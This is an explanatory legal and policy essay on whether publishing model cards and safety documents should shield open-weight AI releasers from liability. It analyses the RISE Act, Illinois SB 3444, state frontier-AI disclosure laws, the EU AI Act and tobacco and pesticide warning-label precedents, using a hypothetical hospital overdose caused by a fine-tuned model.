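# Whether Risk Disclosure Can Replace Liability for Openly Released AI Models

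## Open weights, liability and the proposed exchange

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download and run. The releaser is the person or organisation that first publishes the weights. People harmed by a model may want to sue the releaser, but some legislators have proposed bills that would protect AI developers from certain lawsuits if they publish specified information about their models and the risks. The public would get this information in exchange for giving up some legal claims. Whether that is a good exchange for open-weight models depends on what a releaser can still do after release and on what liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, achieves.

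### What a releaser publishes

A language model consists of a program, which sets the order of the calculations, and a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer produces by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Without the weights, the program produces noise. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) compare the code to a building's blueprint and the weights to its furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. They also stress that openness comes in degrees. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. Meta published the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence and kept the training data private, while the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 under terms that allow almost any use. Llama and R1 are both open-weight models because anyone can run them without asking permission.

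Every use of a closed model runs on the company's computers, and the user receives only the answer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how this lets the company monitor usage, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the company loses all these powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to other software and pass the result on without the company's knowledge.

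The releaser also cannot undo the release. Sites that distribute weights can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else stored or reposted. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) came out in August, and nobody has a reliable way to stop people from using and sharing those copies. The releaser can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

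Releasers have partial substitutes for seeing directly how their models are used. They can embed a fingerprint in the weights so that investigators can trace a modified version to its source. They can also watch public websites for altered copies, or study abuse of a similar model that they host themselves and infer what people do with the downloaded one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these methods and concludes that they do not close the gap in visibility. The methods can reveal kinds of misuse, but a releaser learns very little from them about what a particular hospital or criminal is doing with its model.

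### Two recent releases

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters for programming and long autonomous tasks. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 65.4 percent on the company's in-house software engineering test, above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation (55.3 percent), but below Claude Opus 5.5, a current closed model (85.3 percent).

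The French company Mistral released its Large 4 model both through its own servers and as open weights within a month. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 6 October that Mistral would offer the model on its servers first and publish the weights about three weeks later, after testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. In those weeks Mistral trained the model further and raised its score on one benchmark of computer work from 28 to 41 percent. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 29 October the weights were on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If the testers had found a serious flaw during the preview, Mistral could have corrected it on its own servers for every user at once, which was no longer possible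 after people began downloading the weights.

The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*. Many people will therefore use it through cloud companies, which can see the traffic even though Amazon cannot. Amazon keeps some control over the larger of these companies, because a company that sells outsiders access to Ergo needs a separate contract once its total revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. So Amazon loses all control over a private copy on rented chips, but only part of it when a large firm runs the model for users.

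Demand for open-weight models is growing quickly. Customers of the data company Databricks send requests to AI models through a gateway, where the open-weight share of traffic rose from 7.3 percent in July 2026 to 30.9 percent in November (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

### From the releaser to a stranger

In an imaginary accident with Ergo, Amazon is the releaser and Hugging Face is the host. Hugging Face's page for Ergo carries the files, the licence, ready-made commands for running the model, and the model card, a public document that describes the model's uses, tests, limits and risks. A small software company, the downstream developer, downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, meaning it trains the model further to change its behaviour. It sells the result as an agent that maintains prescription software. A hospital, the deployer,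 buys the agent and runs it. A technician at the hospital, the user, asks the agent to tidy up some old code. The agent confuses milligrams with micrograms, and a patient receives a thousand times the intended dose.

The patient is the third party, who neither chose the model nor used it.

Amazon has tried to settle in advance who is responsible for such an event. It told Millward that customers who download, fine-tune or self-host Ergo must evaluate and safeguard their own deployments. The licence, which must accompany every copy, requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users for medical and other consequential uses. Amazon has also declared that it neither designed nor tested Ergo for the uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, and Cornelißen concludes that whoever builds a product for those uses bears the risk alone. The licence's acceptable use policy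 forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards, but versions with the safeguards bypassed were on Hugging Face within a day of the release.

These terms apply between Amazon and the people who accept them, and the patient did not accept them. A licence can remove the software company's right to complain about a defective model, but not the claim of someone who never agreed to the licence. A statute can remove that person's claim, so a law that grants immunity protects a releaser better than even the most carefully drafted disclaimer.

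### When the law makes someone pay

The patient's claim would fall under tort law, which covers compensation for harm outside a contract. The most common tort is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The hospital would be negligent if it let the agent edit live prescription software without first trying the changes on a copy. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, the software company would owe the patient money even if it had tested the agent as thoroughly as anyone could.

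Two further claims come from the law on defective products. In a design defect claim, the injured person argues that the maker could have used a reasonably safer design and did not. Here, the company could have built the agent to require a pharmacist's approval for every change to a dose. In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that the maker did not adequately disclose a danger, as would be the case if Amazon had known from its tests that Ergo confuses units and had left this off the model card. An adequate warning defeats a failure-to-warn claim but usually not a design defect claim, since a maker that could cheaply have removed a danger does not avoid liability by disclosing it. Courts have yet to settle whether model weights count as a product at all.

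Each of these claims also requires causation. The patient must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, so the claim against the software company fails if the hospital's old code already contained the same error. The link between the conduct and the harm must also be close enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Amazon would argue that its link is too remote, because a company it had never heard of retrained the model before an equally unfamiliar hospital used it.

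How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from Learned Hand, an American federal judge, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. In Hand's test, care is due when its cost is lower than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose tests costing $200,000 would have exposed the confusion over units and allowed Amazon to remove it. Suppose also that the flaw has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. One year's expected loss is 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000. The tests cost less than that, so a releaser that skips them is negligent.

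Open release changes this sum in two opposing ways. A company that hosts its model and would notice the flaw within a month anyway faces a twelfth of the yearly loss, about $42,000, and may reasonably skip the tests. A releaser whose copies run uncorrected for three years faces about $1.5 million. For accidental flaws, then, developers owe more care before an open release because they can't undo it.

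Deliberate misuse is different, because the misuser wants to remove the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard also costs $200,000 and would eliminate a 1 percent chance of a $50 million crime on a hosted model. If enough people strip it from the downloaded copy, it may lower the chance only to 0.7 percent. The expected saving is 0.003 × $50 million, or $150,000, which is less than the safeguard costs, so Hand's test no longer requires it. Nobel and colleagues expect releasers to make a similar argument in court, that nobody can be at fault for failing to build a safety feature that users cannot remove. If judges accept it, releasers will have little reason to include removable safeguards that would still have stopped many people.

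However, the precaution could be waiting, releasing a weaker model, or not releasing one at all, rather than adding a safeguard. A court could find that publishing the weights was itself unreasonable, particularly if the releaser knew that it could neither control misuse nor reverse the release. But B would then include everything the public would have gained from the model, which a judge can't easily estimate. Hand's formula helps organise the argument, but its result is only as reliable as the estimates of its three terms.

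### What liability is for

Two of the four purposes of liability are to encourage care and to compensate victims. A company that expects to pay $500,000 for an accident will spend $200,000 to prevent it. An injured person needs money for treatment whether or not the payment makes anyone more careful.

The third job is to bring out information. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand documents from the other, and the patient's lawyers might obtain test results that the software company never meant to publish. But getting that far is hard. NTIA, a US government agency for communications policy, observed in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that people may fail to sue because they cannot prove that an AI system harmed them, or do not realise that it did.

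Finally, liability determines who bears a loss, as well as whether the patient is compensated. Amazon, the software company, the hospital and their insurers could each pay for all or part of the loss, and if no claim succeeds, the patient bears it. NTIA left open how the parties should share responsibility, and asked whether more of it should fall on those better able to identify and reduce the risk.

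Liability both encourages care and compensates victims, but a policy can do one without the other. A fine paid to the government encourages care but gives the victim nothing. A public fund can compensate the victim, though it may leave the careless party no worse off. Anyone who proposes to replace liability therefore has to explain how the replacement would do each job.

Comparing disclosure with a perfect system of lawsuits would be unfair, because claims over open-weight models already face serious obstacles. Nobel and colleagues write that tracing a particular harm to one contributor in a worldwide network is nearly impossible, and that tort doctrine generally bars claims for purely financial losses. Many open projects have no insurance and almost no money, so a victim who wins against one may collect nothing.

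### The case for the exchange

The best argument for trading liability for disclosure is that the releaser knows the model's weaknesses from testing but controls nothing after release, while the software company and the hospital control a great deal and know much less. The threat of a lawsuit cannot make Amazon supervise a hospital it cannot see, but a duty to publish can get Amazon's knowledge to the people who can use it. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that legal obligations should follow an actor's actual knowledge and control. On that principle, the releaser should inform and the deployer should take care. But Slater is arguing against a duty to monitor downstream use, and it is a further step to say that a releaser who has informed everyone should owe nothing for what it did before release.

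Liability may also discourage developers from disclosing useful information about risks. Published test records and system instructions give a plaintiff's lawyers, in the words of Nobel and colleagues, "a detailed road map" for a negligence case. A cautious legal department will respond by publishing less. Supporters of the exchange can argue that, without the threat of liability, engineers will write candidly about what went wrong in testing.

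The patient could still sue the hospital. If Amazon's model card had warned about units and the hospital had ignored the warning, that claim would be stronger than without the warning. Nobel and colleagues propose that courts expect deployers in fields such as medicine to consult model cards and similar documents. The patient would give up a claim against Amazon, but that claim was always going to be difficult. Volunteer projects, which the cost of a legal defence alone can shut down, could go on releasing models.

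This is a serious argument, but it holds only as far as disclosure does the four jobs. Having to publish a weakness encourages care if customers would then avoid the model, or if the releaser fixes the weakness first to avoid embarrassment. Neither happens if nobody reads the model card. The card gives the public information before any accident, earlier than a lawsuit could. But the releaser chooses what goes into it, whereas a court can order the releaser to hand over information it would rather withhold. NTIA's view was that information from audits and disclosures can help courts assign liability but does not by itself replace suitable liability rules.

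Compensation is the harder problem, because disclosure helps the patient only through a claim against someone else, who must be identifiable, solvent and at fault. Suppose the software company read the warning and built in a check on units, the hospital tested the agent on a copy, and the model still failed in a way that Amazon had described in general terms. Under a negligence rule, neither the software company nor the hospital owes anything. If the disclosure also protects Amazon from liability, the patient bears the whole loss.

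## How disclosure-for-immunity laws are written

Two American bills would grant immunity in exchange for disclosure, but neither has become law. The federal RISE Act deals with everyday mistakes in professional work, such as a wrong dose or an invented legal precedent, while Illinois's SB 3444 deals only with catastrophes. Neither bill contains a rule specifically for open-weight models, so a court would have to decide how the general definitions apply to Amazon, the software company and the hospital.

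### What the RISE Act offers

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, on 12 June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil liability for errors that its AI product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. Learned professionals, such as physicians and lawyers, must have specialised training and a licence, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgement when using tools.

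The RISE Act defines a developer much more broadly, as anyone who trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or distributes it under their own brand. Amazon qualifies because it trained Ergo, and the software company because it fine-tuned Ergo. A hospital that fine-tuned the model for its own pharmacists would also qualify. Hugging Face hosts the files under Amazon's name, so it probably does not qualify and would get no protection.

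To earn the immunity, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card must cover the standard topics of uses, tests, limits and risks, as well as where the training data came from and what the developer has done about the risks. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question and the user normally cannot see, and the developer's directions to the people who rated the model's answers during training. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and proper fields of use.

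However, the bill does not require any particular test. A model card must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, so if nobody in the industry checks whether models confuse units, Amazon does not have to either. No agency reviews the card, and a judge would not examine it until someone has been hurt and the developer claims immunity.

The RISE Act's immunity covers civil liability in general, so it would bar design defect claims as well as claims for failure to warn. Even if the patient's lawyers showed that Amazon had a cheap fix for the confusion over units and decided not to use it, Amazon would owe nothing unless that decision was reckless.

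People who are not clients would also lose claims. Suppose an engineer uses an AI product to check a homeowner's balcony, the product miscalculates the load, and the balcony collapses under a guest. The guest didn't hire the engineer and had no reason to read a model card, but the bill bars liability for the error regardless of who sues.

Under the bill's odd definition, an output is an error if it is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Victims normally have to prove foreseeability to win a negligence case, but here the developer might have to prove it to avoid liability. A developer facing a strict liability claim over an unforeseeable mistake could therefore be unprotected. A failure at a task the product is advertised as able to do also counts as an error, whether or not it was foreseeable. The bill mostly does not cover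 deliberate misuse, the danger that most distinguishes open-weight models from closed ones, because a criminal who strips Ergo's safeguards is not a licensed professional serving a client.

A developer that acted recklessly or with wilful misconduct gets no immunity, and claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation survive. The developer must also update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure. If it misses this deadline, it loses immunity only if the missing update caused the harm and the harm came after the deadline. The bill is therefore more lenient than VentureBeat (2025) suggested when it reported that a developer loses the shield by missing the deadline. If Amazon learned of the confusion over units on 1 March and the patient received the overdose on 20 March, Amazon would keep its immunity without having told anyone, unless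 its silence was reckless. For a failure, the 30 days start only when the developer actually discovers it. A releaser that cannot see how people use its model will discover fewer failures than a company that hosts one, and it gains no legal benefit by looking harder.

### The wrong dose under the RISE Act

The hospital technician who asked the agent to tidy old code probably has no professional licence and no clients, so the RISE Act would not apply. The patient could still sue Amazon, the software company and the hospital.

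If a licensed pharmacist had instead used the agent to convert the dose, both Amazon and the software company could claim immunity. The patient would still have a malpractice claim against the pharmacist, and usually against the hospital as the pharmacist's employer, if a careful pharmacist would have noticed the mistake. Amazon's liability would therefore depend on who used the agent at a hospital Amazon did not know about. The learned intermediary rule for prescription drugs relies on professionals in a similar way, since it has the maker warn the doctor instead of the patient.

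Even when a pharmacist uses the agent, it is unclear what Amazon must have published to be immune. Immunity depends on a model card and a model specification for "the artificial intelligence product", which the bill does not define. If the product is Ergo, Amazon's own documents are enough, and Amazon keeps its immunity even if the software company publishes nothing. The software company would then be the only developer the patient could sue. But if the product is the finished agent, the specification must include a system prompt that the software company wrote and Amazon has never seen. Under that reading, releasers of open-weight models would almost never qualify. The first reading is more workable, but it has a strange result. Amazon would be protected for describing its original model, even though the pharmacist used a version that the software company had since retrained.

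Other terms are also unclear. "Deployment" might mean the day Amazon posted the weights or the day the hospital switched on the agent. Amazon must provide documentation "to learned professionals", but it does not know who they are, and a court would have to decide whether a page on Hugging Face is enough when the pharmacist has seen only the software company's product. The bill also leaves open whether a hospital that had itself fine-tuned Ergo would be immune. The hospital could argue that it was a developer and therefore immune for the model's error, while the patient's lawyers would reply that they were suing over the hospital's supervision of its staff.

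### What Illinois SB 3444 offers

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator from Chicago, filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February 2026. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026), a report on an April hearing, describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need almost four months to reach 10^26. Volunteer projects that a single lawsuit could shut down are far below both limits, so the bill would not protect them.

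The immunity applies to "critical harms", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result either from somebody creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

In return, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol, follow it up to the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol outlines, among other things, how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would indicate a serious risk, and how it secures unreleased weights. The report summarises the test results and the steps the developer took in response. SB 3444 allows the developer to redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information,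 and unlike the RISE Act, it does not require the developer to justify the redactions.

A company that promised in its protocol to have outside experts test its model and then skipped the test would lose its immunity, even if the test had nothing to do with the eventual disaster. But the company writes the protocol itself and can make it easy to follow by promising very little. The bill requires only an illustrative summary of what the developer "may" do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

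Open-weight releasers would have even less to write. The protocol must cover monitoring for harm only to the extent that the developer deploys the model itself. OpenAI would have to explain how it monitors the models it hosts, while a releaser whose model other people run could leave that part almost empty. This reflects what a releaser can realistically do, but the releaser still gets the same immunity as a company that has promised to keep monitoring. The public therefore gives up the same legal claims and gets less in return.

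Some developers would not have to publish anything new. SB 3444 waives the protocol and the report for a model if the developer does not reasonably foresee that its capabilities or risks will differ materially from those of a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that already has a similar protocol also counts as compliant if it agrees to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns codes of practice for general-purpose models, or if it gives a US federal agency access to its models for testing. Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework also counts as compliance with the Illinois bill. A company that obeys California's disclosure law could therefore argue that doing so also gives it immunity in Illinois.

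These shortcuts are also worded too broadly. A developer that takes the European or the federal route "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", but subsection (a) also contains the condition that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Read literally, the wording would treat a reckless company with a federal testing agreement as not reckless. A court would probably reject that reading, but the drafters could have ruled it out with one more line.

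### One patient, then a hundred

A single overdose is not a critical harm, so SB 3444 would not affect the patient's claims. But suppose the software company sells its agent to many hospitals and the same error seriously injures 99 people, with average damages of $2 million. Amazon would face claims of up to $198 million, but it might owe nothing to any of the victims if the error seriously injured 100 people.

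It is unclear how to count the hundred injuries. The bill does not require them to come from a single incident, so Amazon could argue for adding up injuries in different hospitals over several months. The first patient might then have a valid claim in March and lose it in June when the hundredth person was hurt. Amazon would also have to show that the agent acted without meaningful human intervention. The victims would argue that a technician intervened by requesting the work, and Amazon would answer that nobody reviewed what the agent did. If a pharmacist had approved every change, the immunity would probably not apply. A releaser would thus be safest from lawsuits where hospitals had supervised its model least. The parties would also dispute whether the same careless edit would have been a crime if a person had made it.

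If Amazon won these arguments, the victims could still sue the hospitals and probably the software company. SB 3444 defines a developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, at least one frontier model, but it doesn't specify whether fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model is enough. If it isn't enough, the law would protect Amazon, which could pay a hundred victims, but not a small company that almost certainly couldn't.

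The bill would matter most in a case of deliberate misuse. Suppose a stranger removes Ergo's safeguards, uses the model to help make a chemical weapon, and kills a hundred people. The victims' families would have no hospital or software company to sue, and the killer is unlikely to have money. They could hold Amazon liable only by proving recklessness, which generally means that someone knew of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead regardless. They could point out that people strip open-weight models of their safeguards within a day of release and that Amazon knew this. Amazon would answer that it had tested the model, published the results and followed its protocol. The transparency report could help Amazon if the tests found little danger, since that suggests care, or the families if they found a great deal, since that proves Amazon knew of the risk.

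### Where the two bills stand

The RISE Act was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress has not voted on it. In July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, still listed it in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. People can easily confuse the AI bill with a different RISE Act, S. 3589, which passed the Senate on 9 November 2026, according to the tracking site FastDemocracy's *RISE Act* (2026).

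SB 3444 has not come to a vote. The Illinois Senate moved the bill's deadline three times and, on 22 May 2026, sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. The Illinois General Assembly's page for *SB3444* (2026) listed no later action as of mid-June.

The bill had lost its best-known supporter by then. In April, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) relayed the statement from the AI publication Transformer. Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it moved towards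 common national standards, but had said nothing about the safe harbour, and that some people mistook this for an endorsement. The bill's first operative sentence grants immunity, so it is hard to see how a company could support the bill and have no view on that part. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires disclosure and grants no immunity.

Illinois voters may not like the exchange much either. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, said 90 percent of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, as Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reported in April. But the question, as the group described it, did not mention what the companies would publish in return for the exemption, so the poll is weak evidence of how voters view the exchange.

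### Disclosure laws that leave lawsuits alone

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose safety information but do not give them immunity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. OpenAI cites its support for the law as part of its effort to raise safety standards, according to Fortune (2026). Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the final version had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. Dropping the liability provisions did not give developers immunity, because it left ordinary tort law unchanged.

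New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found that the three laws have the same core requirements. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state.

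Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027, but under its final text large developers do not need a published framework or an annual independent audit until January 2028. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The two start dates explain why LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives an effective date of 1 January 2027, while the Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the date from 2027 to 2028. The duty to publish transparency reports has no later date of its own, so it begins in 2027. In that first year the reports may contain little about risk, because they have to summarise only the risk assessments that a company carries out under its framework, which is not required until 2028.

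The Illinois Act clearly covers open-weight releases. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others for use, modification or copying, and it must publish the transparency report by then. The developer may redact trade secrets and some security information, but it has to explain each redaction, keep the original for five years and show it to the auditor. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and the money goes to a state fund rather than to anyone a model has injured.

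One clause of the Act bars private lawsuits over violations, so the patient could not sue Amazon merely for failing to publish a report. Another preserves all existing rights and remedies, so the patient could still bring every claim available before the Act and use Amazon's published documents as evidence. The "safe-harbor provision" that Davis Wright Tremaine mentions only lets a company avoid state penalties by meeting an equivalent federal standard. It does not protect the company from lawsuits by victims.

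These laws considerably weaken the case for SB 3444. The Illinois Act requires roughly the same documents from roughly the same companies, plus an audit, without taking away anyone's right to sue. The laws have less bearing on the RISE Act, which covers smaller developers and would lead to the disclosure of system prompts and ordinary failure modes. The Illinois Act would not make Amazon disclose that Ergo confuses milligrams with micrograms, because a wrong dose for one patient is not a catastrophic risk.

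The European Union instead exempts providers of some open models from documentation duties. Article 53 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to inform the companies that build on their models. Article 53(2) removes both duties if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models that pose a systemic risk do not qualify, and the Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 operations. Ergo's licence is probably not free and open-source in this sense, because it forbids certain uses and requires large hosting companies to sign a separate contract.

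A European releaser that qualifies under Article 53(2) writes less documentation but can still be sued. The EU's Product Liability Directive and national law decide whether an injured person receives compensation. The software company may lack a document it would have found useful, although it can test the weights itself. Under the RISE Act, an American releaser would write more documentation and face fewer lawsuits.

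### Why supporters want the exchange

Senator Cynthia Lummis's main argument is that professionals need to know what a tool can do before they rely on it. Her office argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that a physician or engineer who has this information should remain responsible for their advice, and that present rules expose developers to legal risk even when professionals use their tools responsibly. The argument works best for a closed product, where one company writes the system prompt and knows which professionals are its customers. With an open-weight model, a downstream developer usually writes the prompt that matters. The announcement also gives no estimate of how much investment the fear of lawsuits has prevented.

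Some people who worry about the most dangerous AI systems also liked the RISE Act, because it would open up information that companies keep secret. According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo of the nonprofit AI Futures Project said the group had advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed the result. He worried that companies might redact too much, that 30 days could be too long to wait for information in a crisis, and that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. The last concern is the most serious, because a company will be most tempted to refuse disclosure when its documents would be most embarrassing, and a law that simply required disclosure would not give it that choice.

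Supporters of SB 3444 argued mostly that rules should be consistent across states. Niedermeyer warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology industry group, told the April hearing that smaller companies struggle to keep up with different state laws and that some companies might leave Illinois, as Cutinello reported. OpenAI had made a related request to California in August 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the governor to let companies satisfy state law through federal and international frameworks. The deemed-compliance routes in SB 3444 apply much the same idea.

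This is a reasonable argument for uniform rules, but it does not show that the rule should be immunity, since a common duty to compensate victims would be just as uniform. SB 3444 would also have made the patchwork worse in one respect, because an Illinois statute cannot control how courts in other states apply their own laws. After a disaster that crossed state lines, some families could have sued a developer while others could not. The RISE Act would avoid this by overriding state law.

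OpenAI's broader reason was that bills like SB 3444 reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use advanced AI. Two law professors who spoke to Munis disagreed. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on a company's state of mind, so requiring victims to prove recklessness holds developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a weak requirement. The bill's text supports Weil's objection. A developer could write an undemanding protocol, or rely on one it already had, and the bill's only penalty for a bad protocol is the loss of an immunity that the developer did not have before.

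A third proposal, unlike both bills, is designed for open models. In *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Wong (2025) recommends that Congress consider liability shields that vary with a project's risk. Developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, could receive broad protection when third parties misuse their work. Wong argues that clearer legal limits would reduce uncertainty and encourage innovation. One advantage of the proposal is that it focuses on misuse by others, which a releaser can do least about.

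But Wong's proposal is not a disclosure-for-immunity law, because developers would not have to publish anything to receive the shield. Wong recommends tools for tracing changes to a model and voluntary guidelines for secure deployment, but neither is a condition of protection. Wong also leaves open who would assign the risk levels and what developers of higher-risk models would receive. A general-purpose open-weight model's risk level could change after release. The same copy of Ergo could help a student with algebra and later edit a hospital's prescriptions, and Congress would have to decide whether Amazon's protection depended on the model it released or on what the hospital did with it.

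## Where a warning has already replaced liability

The RISE Act and SB 3444 would bar some lawsuits in return for warnings, as American law already does for certain claims against the makers of cigarettes, pesticides and prescription drugs, and against companies that publish forecasts. But each of these existing rules still allows other claims, and most depend on a reader who can understand the warning and act on it, whereas an open-weight release may have no such reader.

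### A label on every pack

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family took three cigarette makers to court, and a jury found that before 1966 one of them, Liggett, had failed to warn her and had broken promises in its advertising. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for the broken promises. Her estate received nothing because the jury decided she had knowingly taken the risk and was 80 percent responsible.

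Federal law has required a health warning on every cigarette pack since 1966, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) which claims that law displaced. A 1965 statute stopped legislatures and agencies from requiring other wording but did not bar lawsuits. A 1969 statute barred any state "requirement or prohibition" on cigarette advertising or promotion that was based on smoking and health. Four justices held that this barred some lawsuits too, because the threat of damages can control a company's conduct as effectively as a regulation. Three justices would have preserved every claim and two would have barred them all, so the position of the four decided the case.

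After *Cipollone*, smokers could no longer argue that advertisements since 1969 should have carried clearer warnings, or that the advertisements had cancelled out the label by playing down the danger. They could still sue over broken promises, deliberate fraud, a conspiracy to hide evidence, and careless testing or research. The companies conceded that state law could require a demonstrably safer design. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court also let smokers claim that the word "light" had deceived them. The RISE Act would therefore restrict an injured person's right to sue more than the cigarette label did, because its immunity includes design claims.

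The label did not protect the companies from everyone else who bore the cost of smoking. Smokers could heed the warning and quit, but the label gave state governments no way to avoid paying for smokers' illnesses through Medicaid, so they sued to recover the money. The economists Viscusi and Hersch describe how the 1998 settlement made the companies pay through what amounted to a tax on each pack.

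The cigarette label is out of date. Popova, Massey and Giordano (2024), in *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, recount that the original proposals named cancer, heart disease and death. Under pressure from the industry, Congress settled for a caution that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and forbade states from requiring anything stronger. The current wording dates from 1985. Congress ordered larger warnings with pictures in 2009, but tobacco companies have blocked them in court ever since, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the latest delay, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*. Popova and her co-authors found that large pictorial warnings on plain packs do change behaviour. Tobacco companies therefore had a strong reason to resist such warnings.

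The public learned much from lawsuits that it had not learned from the label. The tobacco industry boasted for more than 40 years that it had never lost a case. WHO's *Litigation* (2017) describes how a 1994 case then led to the release of millions of pages of internal documents, which showed that the companies had concealed what they knew. In 2006 a federal judge ruled against them under a racketeering law and ordered them to publish corrections about addiction, disease and their manipulation of cigarette design to deliver more nicotine. The corrections first appeared on prime-time television in 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. If the label had barred all liability claims from 1966, journalists and Congress might have obtained some of these documents, but the companies could probably have kept most of them private.

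### The agency behind the label

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Federal law required Monsanto to use the label the Environmental Protection Agency had approved, so a state jury could not hold the company liable for omitting a warning it had no right to add.

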